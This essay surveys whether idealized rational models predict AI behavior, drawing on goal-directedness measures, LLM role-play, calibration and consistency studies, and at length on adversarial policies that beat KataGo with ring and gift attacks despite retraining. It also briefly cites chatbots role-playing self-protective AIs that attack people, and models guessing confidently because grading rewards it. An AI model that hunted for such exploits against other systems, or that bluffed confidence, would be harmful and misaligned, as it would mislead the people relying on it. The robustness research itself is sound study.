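*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. The paper tests this method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The device model predicts each move using only the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. The agent model assumes the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes an optimal step towards it.

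Neither model starts out knowing which rule or balloon is the right one. Each averages over the possibilities and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. If both models are equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given path) = P(path given agent) / (P(path given agent) + P(path given device))

The chance that the triangle is an agent is the probability the agent model assigned to the triangle's path, divided by the sum of the probabilities the two models assigned to that path. The table shows each model's loss, or negative log score, for the whole path.

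| What the triangle did | Device model's loss | Agent model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent model assigned its path about 940 times the probability that the device model did. The agent model also assigned the higher probability when the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, so attributing a goal to a system can help predict its behavior even when the system is inefficient.

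The better model in this comparison can still be useless for prediction. Orseau and colleagues calculated a 92% chance that the randomly moving triangle was a device. But a forecaster who gave each of the four possible moves a 25% chance every time would have had a lower loss (138.6) than either model.

The result also depends on which goals the forecaster considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent model that allowed only one goal predicted this worse than the device model, with a loss of 92.1 against 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent model's loss fell to 30.3. We might also say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but the agent model couldn't use that goal because the only goals it considered were the four balloons.

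*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develop a different mathematical theory, in which there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. The second paper questions whether behavioral tests can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle. If "it wants the blue balloon" predicts the triangle's next move better than any simple rule, a forecaster can use it without deciding whether the triangle is really an agent.

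### Measuring how much a goal helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The first step is to choose a utility function that might describe the goal. For a single decision, the goal-based model then assumes that

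P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the option)

The number β represents how reliably the system chooses better options. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best one. This is the most random behavior that achieves a given expected utility, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond how well the system does. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever β best predicts the system's choices, and calculate

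MEG = average of ln P(option chosen) − ln(1 / number of options)

MEG is the goal-based model's average log score minus the log score of a random guess. If the system makes several decisions, we add up these differences.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With the best β, the model also predicts an 80% chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese, so its average score is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50. A random guess scores ln(0.5) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference between the two scores, 0.19.

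| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Assuming that the mouse wants cheese therefore becomes more useful as the mouse gets better at reaching it. A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure counts reliable avoidance as goal-directed.

But MEG compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. The rule "it moves towards the smell of cheese" would predict the mouse's behavior equally well without mentioning goals.

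A search for the most predictive goal may also find a goal other than the one the designers chose. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent had to reach. The agent's MEG for this goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for the goal, MEG stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better.

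The triviality objection returns if we apply the measure to a language model's own text. If the utility functions are flexible enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. It would make more sense to measure it towards an effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. Even then, a high score in one setting may not carry over to another, where a different goal might predict the system's behavior better.

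### Who has the beliefs when a language model talks?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the beliefs and goals we see in a chatbot belong to a character the model is playing, not to the model itself. If the prompt describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say.

Shanahan and colleagues' best example is the game of 20 questions. A person will choose an object and stick with it, but a chatbot may make up each answer to fit the ones before. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say it was thinking of a piano. If the player then asks it to generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its answers equally well. A forecaster who had assumed it believed the object was a piano would be wrong. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in a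 hidden monologue. Many newer models do reason privately before they answer.

Role play can also explain false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, and we can predict some of the model's other answers by asking what that person would say.

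We can still take the intentional stance, but towards the character the model plays. We also have to predict which character that will be, and it can change during a conversation. Science fiction has many stories about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that the right prompt can lead a chatbot to play such a system. Their argument is about models before fine-tuning, though. Developers now train models heavily to behave as one assistant, which may make the character more stable.

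Other philosophers dispute that a language model only continues text. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) cites *LLMs are not just next token predictors* by Downes, Forber and Grzankowski. Under Dennett's definition, the model itself has beliefs if ascribing them to it predicts its behavior reliably and widely enough.

We could test whether to ascribe a belief to the model or to the character it is playing by changing the character. Suppose a model plays a doctor, a novelist and a travel agent, and all three give the same wrong date for a treaty. Ascribing the mistaken belief to the model lets us predict what a fourth character will say. If only the novelist gives that date, it is better to ascribe the belief to the novelist. Either way, a character that can send emails can affect the real world, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing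 an agent and being one matters less in that case.

### Capability and the choice of stance

Dennett recommends the intentional stance when we have reason to think a system is well designed for its goals and the other stances are impractical. Greater capability can help meet both conditions. A system that makes fewer mistakes is closer to the ideal, and if it is also larger and more complicated, it is harder to predict from its inner workings. Fewer mistakes make the intentional stance more accurate, but added complexity only makes the other stances harder to use, so the intentional stance could become the best method available without predicting any better than before.

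We also learn little about how a system works from accurate forecasts of its behavior. Dennett was confident that if he asked 1,000 American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than 900 would say 35, and he expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. His forecast depends on their being good at arithmetic, not on how they do it, so it can't be used to predict which harder problems they would get wrong.

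For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it. On this view, greater capability does not give the ideal model a general advantage, and a forecaster should use it in the domains where it predicts better than the alternatives. She might assume that a coding system is trying to make its programs pass their tests, but use what she knows about its training to predict how it will count the words in a list. When a new version comes out, she can try both methods on new lists before deciding whether to treat it as rational when it counts, too.

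## Do superhuman game players still make errors that humans can exploit?

Assuming that a system is rational should work best in board games, where the rules fix the system's goal and options, and opponents look for its mistakes in every game. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

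KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search explores sequences of promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Go researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training pushed the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search ranked highest, and its win estimates toward the results of the games.

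### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started untrained, so the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

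The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and it loses the game when the adversary captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

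| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows differ by only five wins (41 against 36), which could easily be chance, but both win rates are clearly below 97.3%.

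The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, but the adversary is bad enough at Go that those amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because Elo always favors the player with the higher rating.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other top Go programs.

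In game theory, exploiting a player means doing better against it than anyone could against a perfect player. It doesn't require a money pump. Whether someone can exploit KataGo depends on what they know, as with the bookmaker and the digit of π. Pelrine could exploit it only after seeing the adversary's games.

### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

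In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this training. They also tested two other defenses.

| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
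| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Long, thin ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of network | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking a stone back. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes which moves the rule forbids. The attacker needed only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

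In the nine-round defense, the researchers trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated. With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. But the last adversary, trained against that final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained without playing the intermediate versions, found the long, thin ring with less than 5% of the defender's computation.

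The third defense was a Go program with a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighboring patches. KataGo's developer suggested that this network had learned a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but a ring attack still beat it. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

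Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely meets these rings, and when it does, its opponent misjudges them too. Training can't remove the mistake if no opponent exploits it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

A note from April 2025 in KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of specialized networks, still described Go networks in general as weak with very large groups and races to capture. That October, the developers added an experimental option for people who use KataGo to analyze games. When the option is on and a user shows KataGo a good move it had overlooked, then steps back to an earlier position, KataGo is far more likely to find that move, according to the release notes collected in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). This is a small version of learning from a mistake, but a person has to show KataGo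 the move first, and the option is off by default.

KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own in August 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they analyze games significantly better and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures, and AI Sensei sells analysis based on KataGo. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published how often attackers beat these networks. They may be vulnerable, since the earlier transformer was.

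In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He seems to have won by protecting his lead and fighting well, since reports of the games don't describe a ring attack. He told reporters before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game," according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

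KataGo won the first game after playing an unusual second move. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it also made his month of preparation useless. In the second game, KataGo played a long standard opening. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it without error for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications.

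Before the deciding game, AI analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning because of his head start. If he had the same chance in each of the three games, the probability of his losing at least one would be about 3%, but he lost the first. Go programs usually learn their estimates from games against themselves, so 99% is roughly how often a program, rather than a human, would win from that position.

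Shin also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). KataGo's training may explain this. A program that models its opponent as equally strong gives little value to setting a trap, because that opponent would probably see it. An ideal agent that knew it was playing a human would give more weight to the chance of a mistake. Shin warned against reading too much into three games, and said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo even with two stones.

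### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines are known to struggle with fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has a defense that the other side can't break. A human may see that the defense will hold, but an engine that counts pieces and searches move by move may keep reporting a winning advantage, because no single line of play proves that the attack has failed.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, in which Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish rated one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its rating stayed above +3, which corresponds roughly to a chance of winning above 99%, for over 100 moves.

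Stockfish judges some fortresses correctly. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on variations of a puzzle named after the physicist Roger Penrose. It recognized some of them as draws, probably because they left fewer moves to calculate, but failed on others, perhaps because one side had so many more pieces.

Chess engines lose some blind spots as they improve. When the program AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, a commentator picked out two key positions that Stockfish 8 had evaluated wrongly. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that later versions of Stockfish evaluate the AlphaZero games better and identify one of Stockfish 8's moves as a crucial mistake. The evidence on fortresses predates the engines of 2026, so it isn't clear how many fortresses current versions still get wrong.

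We can sometimes detect an engine's errors without knowing the right answer. For example, once neither side can castle, a position and its mirror image must have the same value, so if an engine rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used logical constraints like this one to find errors by the chess engine Leela.

A person who recognizes a fortress can predict the direction of Stockfish's error, so Stockfish isn't epistemically efficient relative to that person in that position. But this doesn't necessarily help the person beat it. If the position is already a draw, Stockfish may lose nothing by overrating it. The error matters when Stockfish has a winning position and lets its opponent reach a fortress, and even then Stockfish usually loses only half a point. The ring attack is much worse for KataGo, because it turns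 a won game into a loss.

### When "KataGo wins" is a good forecast

"KataGo wins" is a reliable forecast against ordinary opponents. Suppose KataGo beats them 99% of the time at 4,096 visits, and a forecaster always gives it a 99% chance of winning. The table shows the forecaster's expected log score. Always giving KataGo a 50% chance would score −0.69.

| Opponent | KataGo's win rate | Score of the 99% forecast |
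|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 99% | −0.06 |
| The original ring adversary | 2.7% | −4.48 |

If one game in 1,000 is against the adversary, KataGo's overall win rate falls only from 99% to 98.9%. A forecast that gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning each game scores worse than a 50% forecast only if more than about one game in seven is against the adversary.

Past games don't show how common such opponents will be. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Once someone knows how to win, they can play as often as they like, and prize money would give them a reason to play more. A forecaster who expects an adaptive opponent therefore needs to know how KataGo does against the best attack that opponent could find, which its average record doesn't show.

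### What the Go attacks say about efficiency

Skeptics can point out that Go is about as favorable a test as the efficiency view could have. The program has a known goal and few kinds of action, and it is far stronger than any human in normal play. Yet when it faces the ring attack, it makes an error that a person can foresee and that amateurs could easily avoid. Tseng and colleagues report that people can easily teach a novice to defend against this attack.

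The error would also mislead anyone who followed Yudkowsky's advice to assume that a strong player's strange move is better than it looks. An amateur who watched KataGo leave its ring of stones undefended would wrongly conclude that the ring was safe.

The failed defenses are a problem for the self-correction proof, which assumes that an AI will fix any bias it knows about. KataGo's developers knew about this bias and trained the program on examples of it, but new versions of the same trick still worked. KataGo's network seems to treat the rings as separate problems, even though a human would see only unimportant differences between them.

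Defenders of the efficiency view can reply that efficiency is relative to an observer, and that for years no human seems to have found the flaw. A program trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo found it, and humans then copied its strategy. Unaided humans may therefore have been right to treat KataGo as efficient until 2022, at least in the games they played.

Failing to find an error is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that the two top programs for the board game Awari chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases when researchers checked them against a database of perfect play. People had assumed that both programs were almost perfect. Such errors are compatible with the efficiency view as long as nobody can foresee them. But the ring attack shows that an observer can suddenly become able to foresee a system's errors even though the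 system hasn't changed.

More search also made attacks harder, but didn't reliably stop them. The ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. The long, thin ring almost stopped working as visits rose from 512 to 4,096, but the larger ring still won most of its games at 65,536.

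Another possible response is that KataGo isn't superhuman, as the title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests. This preserves the claim that superhuman systems make no foreseeable errors. But if one successful attack is enough to show that a system was never superhuman, we can't call any system superhuman based on its average results, so the claim no longer helps us forecast what a particular system will do.

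The defenders' best point is that KataGo couldn't learn from the attacks. Its network stayed fixed while the attacker trained, and it began every game with no memory of the last. A person who lost a ring of stones in one game would be careful in the next, and a more general AI system might be too. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest generating a much larger variety of attacks for training, or updating the defending system while the attacker is still learning.

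A contest in which both sides keep learning would be a better test. Researchers could let a 2026 version of KataGo study each batch of losses and retrain, while new attackers train with 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. If the attackers kept finding rings that beat it at 4,096 visits, defenders of the efficiency view should stop expecting a system to become efficient just because it can study its losses. Skeptics should change their minds if new attackers could win only by using more computation than all of KataGo's training, and no human could learn to win from their games.

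## Do beliefs become more accurate and consistent as language models improve?

KataGo has beliefs about little except Go, but a language model will state a probability for almost anything. Researchers can therefore test its beliefs directly for calibration, consistency and correct updating.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Her beliefs are consistent if they obey the probability axioms. If she gives 60% to A and 50% to not-A, a bookmaker can make a sure profit of $0.10 by selling her a ticket on each, for $0.60 and $0.50, that pays $1 if it is true. If she updates correctly, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If a court ruling on a merger is equally likely to go either way, and she expects to be 80% sure the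 merger will happen after one ruling and 40% sure after the other, she should be 60% sure now.

None of these properties guarantees another. Suppose half of all evenings are cloudy, and it rains on 70% of the days after a cloudy evening and 10% of the days after a clear one. Then it rains on 40% of days.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | Consistent | Today's forecast equals tomorrow's expected forecast |
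|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the sky but says 40% for rain and 60% for dry every evening, then changes rain to 70% or 10% the next morning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always says 90% for rain and 10% for dry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says 40% to every question, including both "rain" and "dry" for the same day, when 40% of all the questions come true | Yes | No | Yes |

The forecasters who never change their minds pass the last test without learning anything, so passing it is only weak evidence of good reasoning.

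### How sure models are, and how often they are right

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others showed that language models could state calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately (recounted in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found the model well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. Unlike pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities, later training mostly rewards the answer itself.

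Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.2 points for guessing and 0 for saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score for guessing would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model would do better to say "I don't know".

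An expected-utility model correctly predicts a language model's guessing if the forecaster knows how developers graded the answers. But because language models guess, a confident answer from one is weak evidence of a confident belief.

By 2026, some models were almost perfectly calibrated on some tasks, while others were far too confident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compares 12 models on chemistry questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests AI agents that answer questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict whether it could solve open problems in geometry.

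| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chemistry questions | 84% | 84% | *The Illusion of Certainty* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and others | Chemistry questions | 99–100% | 56–72% | *The Illusion of Certainty* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering | About 98% | About 82% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
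| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list 100 open problems that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9.

The model still solved a larger share of the problems it was more confident about. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

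Part of the gap may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates for thousands of open problems contain random errors, the problems it puts above 50% will include many that it overestimated. An ideal reasoner would anticipate this and lower its estimates.

Evidence on whether stronger models are better calibrated is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

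(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Within each generation of a company's models, the larger model scored better. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was slightly worse with high effort, at 0.121. Newer models weren't always better, and one of Google's most recent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last with 0.367.

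The researchers conclude that model size and reasoning effort both predict calibration, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16. If both figures rise to 90%, the score improves to 0.09, although calibration is perfect in both cases. The larger models' better scores may therefore partly reflect greater accuracy rather than better calibration.

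### Do related forecasts add up?

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used logical constraints to find errors by the chess engine Leela. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short forecasting questions, and both models gave inconsistent answers even to simple pairs of questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't. Researchers can check for these inconsistencies before the outcomes are known.

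*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and more models. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each of five checks on questions from prediction websites.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 56% |
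| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% |

To measure how badly a model fails, the researchers treat its probabilities as prices in a market where each price moves as a trader buys or sells. Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the model gives p to A and q to not-A, this profit is

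V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.01. This is less than the bookmaker's 0.1 because the prices move against the trader. With p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the sum is again 0.1 away from 1, but V is about 0.057, because an error of a few percentage points changes the odds much more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01.

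Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. The correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. For the conditional check alone, it was 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was much less reliable, with a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions. These correlations may simply reflect better models doing better at everything, since error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU also had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores.

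Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit the negation rule, under which the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. This reduced the model's violations of the rule but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other consistency checks. A forecaster can satisfy the negation rule without being accurate, for example by giving every event a 50% probability.

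We can see why with the forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A. The simplest repair subtracts 0.05 from each, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. If A happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 to 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405. If A doesn't happen, it falls from 0.61 to 0.605, so the repair improves the pair either way. But if A happens, the squared error for A alone rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. A user who asks only one of the two questions may therefore get a worse answer after the repair.

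Inconsistency persists in newer systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search. For each question, they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of questions in which each answer implies the next. The forecaster answered each question separately, and its probabilities were inconsistent in all three cases. For questions paired with their opposites, its average squared error was 0.047, about what we'd get if the two probabilities always added up to 1.22 or 0.78 instead of 1.

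Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a whole group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This cut the three measures of inconsistency by 83–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Giving the smaller model the probabilities without the reasoning improved the score by only 2.7%. So most of the gain came from taking facts or arguments that the forecaster had used for one question and applying them to related questions where it hadn't used them.

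The two studies used different questions and measures, so we can't compare their results to see how much consistency improved between o1-mini and GPT-5.1. A model might also be more consistent if asked all the related questions at once. But people usually ask a forecaster one question at a time, and anyone who inferred GPT-5.1's answer to one question from its answer to another could be far off.

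### Do models revise their beliefs correctly?

The expected-evidence check partly tests updating. Like the merger example, it compares a model's forecast today with the average of the forecasts it gives for each way the evidence could turn out. o1-mini failed this check about half the time.

The check depends on conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, found in about 2025 that AI systems at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than the best humans at these questions.

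Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how language models update on evidence in a prompt. Suppose a model has seen 10 tosses of a possibly biased coin and gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. We let the model generate toss 11 itself, add the result to the prompt, and ask about toss 12. Over many repetitions, the average forecast for toss 12 should still be 60%, because a toss the model generated itself gives it no new information about the coin. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. The researchers found that the language models violated this property and concluded that the models weren't doing Bayesian inference.

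That conclusion may not apply to a model's beliefs about text. When people invent a series of coin tosses, they tend to avoid long runs of heads. A Bayesian who suspected a person had made up the series would expect tails after several heads, and so would fail a test that assumes the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

Training can also teach models to update their beliefs better. In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that language models' predictions improved too little as the models saw more of a user's choices. Training the models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian improved their updating on that task and some others. A model's failure to update may therefore come from its training rather than a permanent limit.

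### Predicting a transformer with Bayes' rule

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the strongest evidence for idealized models of AI systems. Its idealized model almost perfectly predicted transformers' outputs throughout training without using their weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. They first chose a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of colors. For each training example, they picked one of these urns at random and drew a series of balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw.

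A Bayesian could assume that the urn is one of those in the training set and work out which ones fit the balls drawn so far (the memorizing predictor), or assume that the urn could contain any mix (the generalizing predictor).

Suppose there are two colors and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 20% red, and the first four balls include three reds. The memorizing predictor gives the first urn a probability of

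0.9³ × 0.1 / (0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.92

and so predicts red with a probability of 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 84%. The generalizing predictor starts with every mix equally likely, which gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%.

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the transformer's forecast will be a weighted average:

Forecast = w × memorizing forecast + (1 − w) × generalizing forecast

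The weight w is a Bayesian probability. It rises if memorizing has predicted the training data better and falls if memorizing requires a more complex solution. With many urns there is more to memorize, so the transformer generalizes. With longer training, the better fit of memorizing eventually outweighs its complexity, and the transformer can switch to memorizing, which makes it worse at predicting balls from new urns.

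The researchers found the same pattern when transformers learned to fit lines to points and to classify objects. Their model has only three adjustable numbers for each setting. After they fitted these numbers under some training conditions, the model also predicted the transformers' outputs under conditions not used in the fitting. Predicting exact probabilities in this way is a much harder test than predicting that a strong player will win. The model also explains why a transformer gets worse on new urns with more training, which would otherwise look like a failure to learn.

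Such predictions require detailed knowledge of the tasks and the training. The transformers in these experiments were small, and the researchers had designed the tasks, so they could calculate each ideal predictor's output exactly. Nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet. More training also didn't always bring the transformer closer to the predictor that works best on new urns, so a forecaster has to know both how varied the training data was and how long training lasted to tell which ideal it will resemble.

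The tasks involved no goals or choices beyond predicting the data, so the results support the half of the ideal model that concerns beliefs. They don't test whether a system acts to maximize expected utility.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Forecasting tournaments use messier questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of professional human forecasters. The spring 2026 scores below are from Metaculus, and the rest are from *AI forecasting in 2026*. A negative score means the humans did better.

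| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
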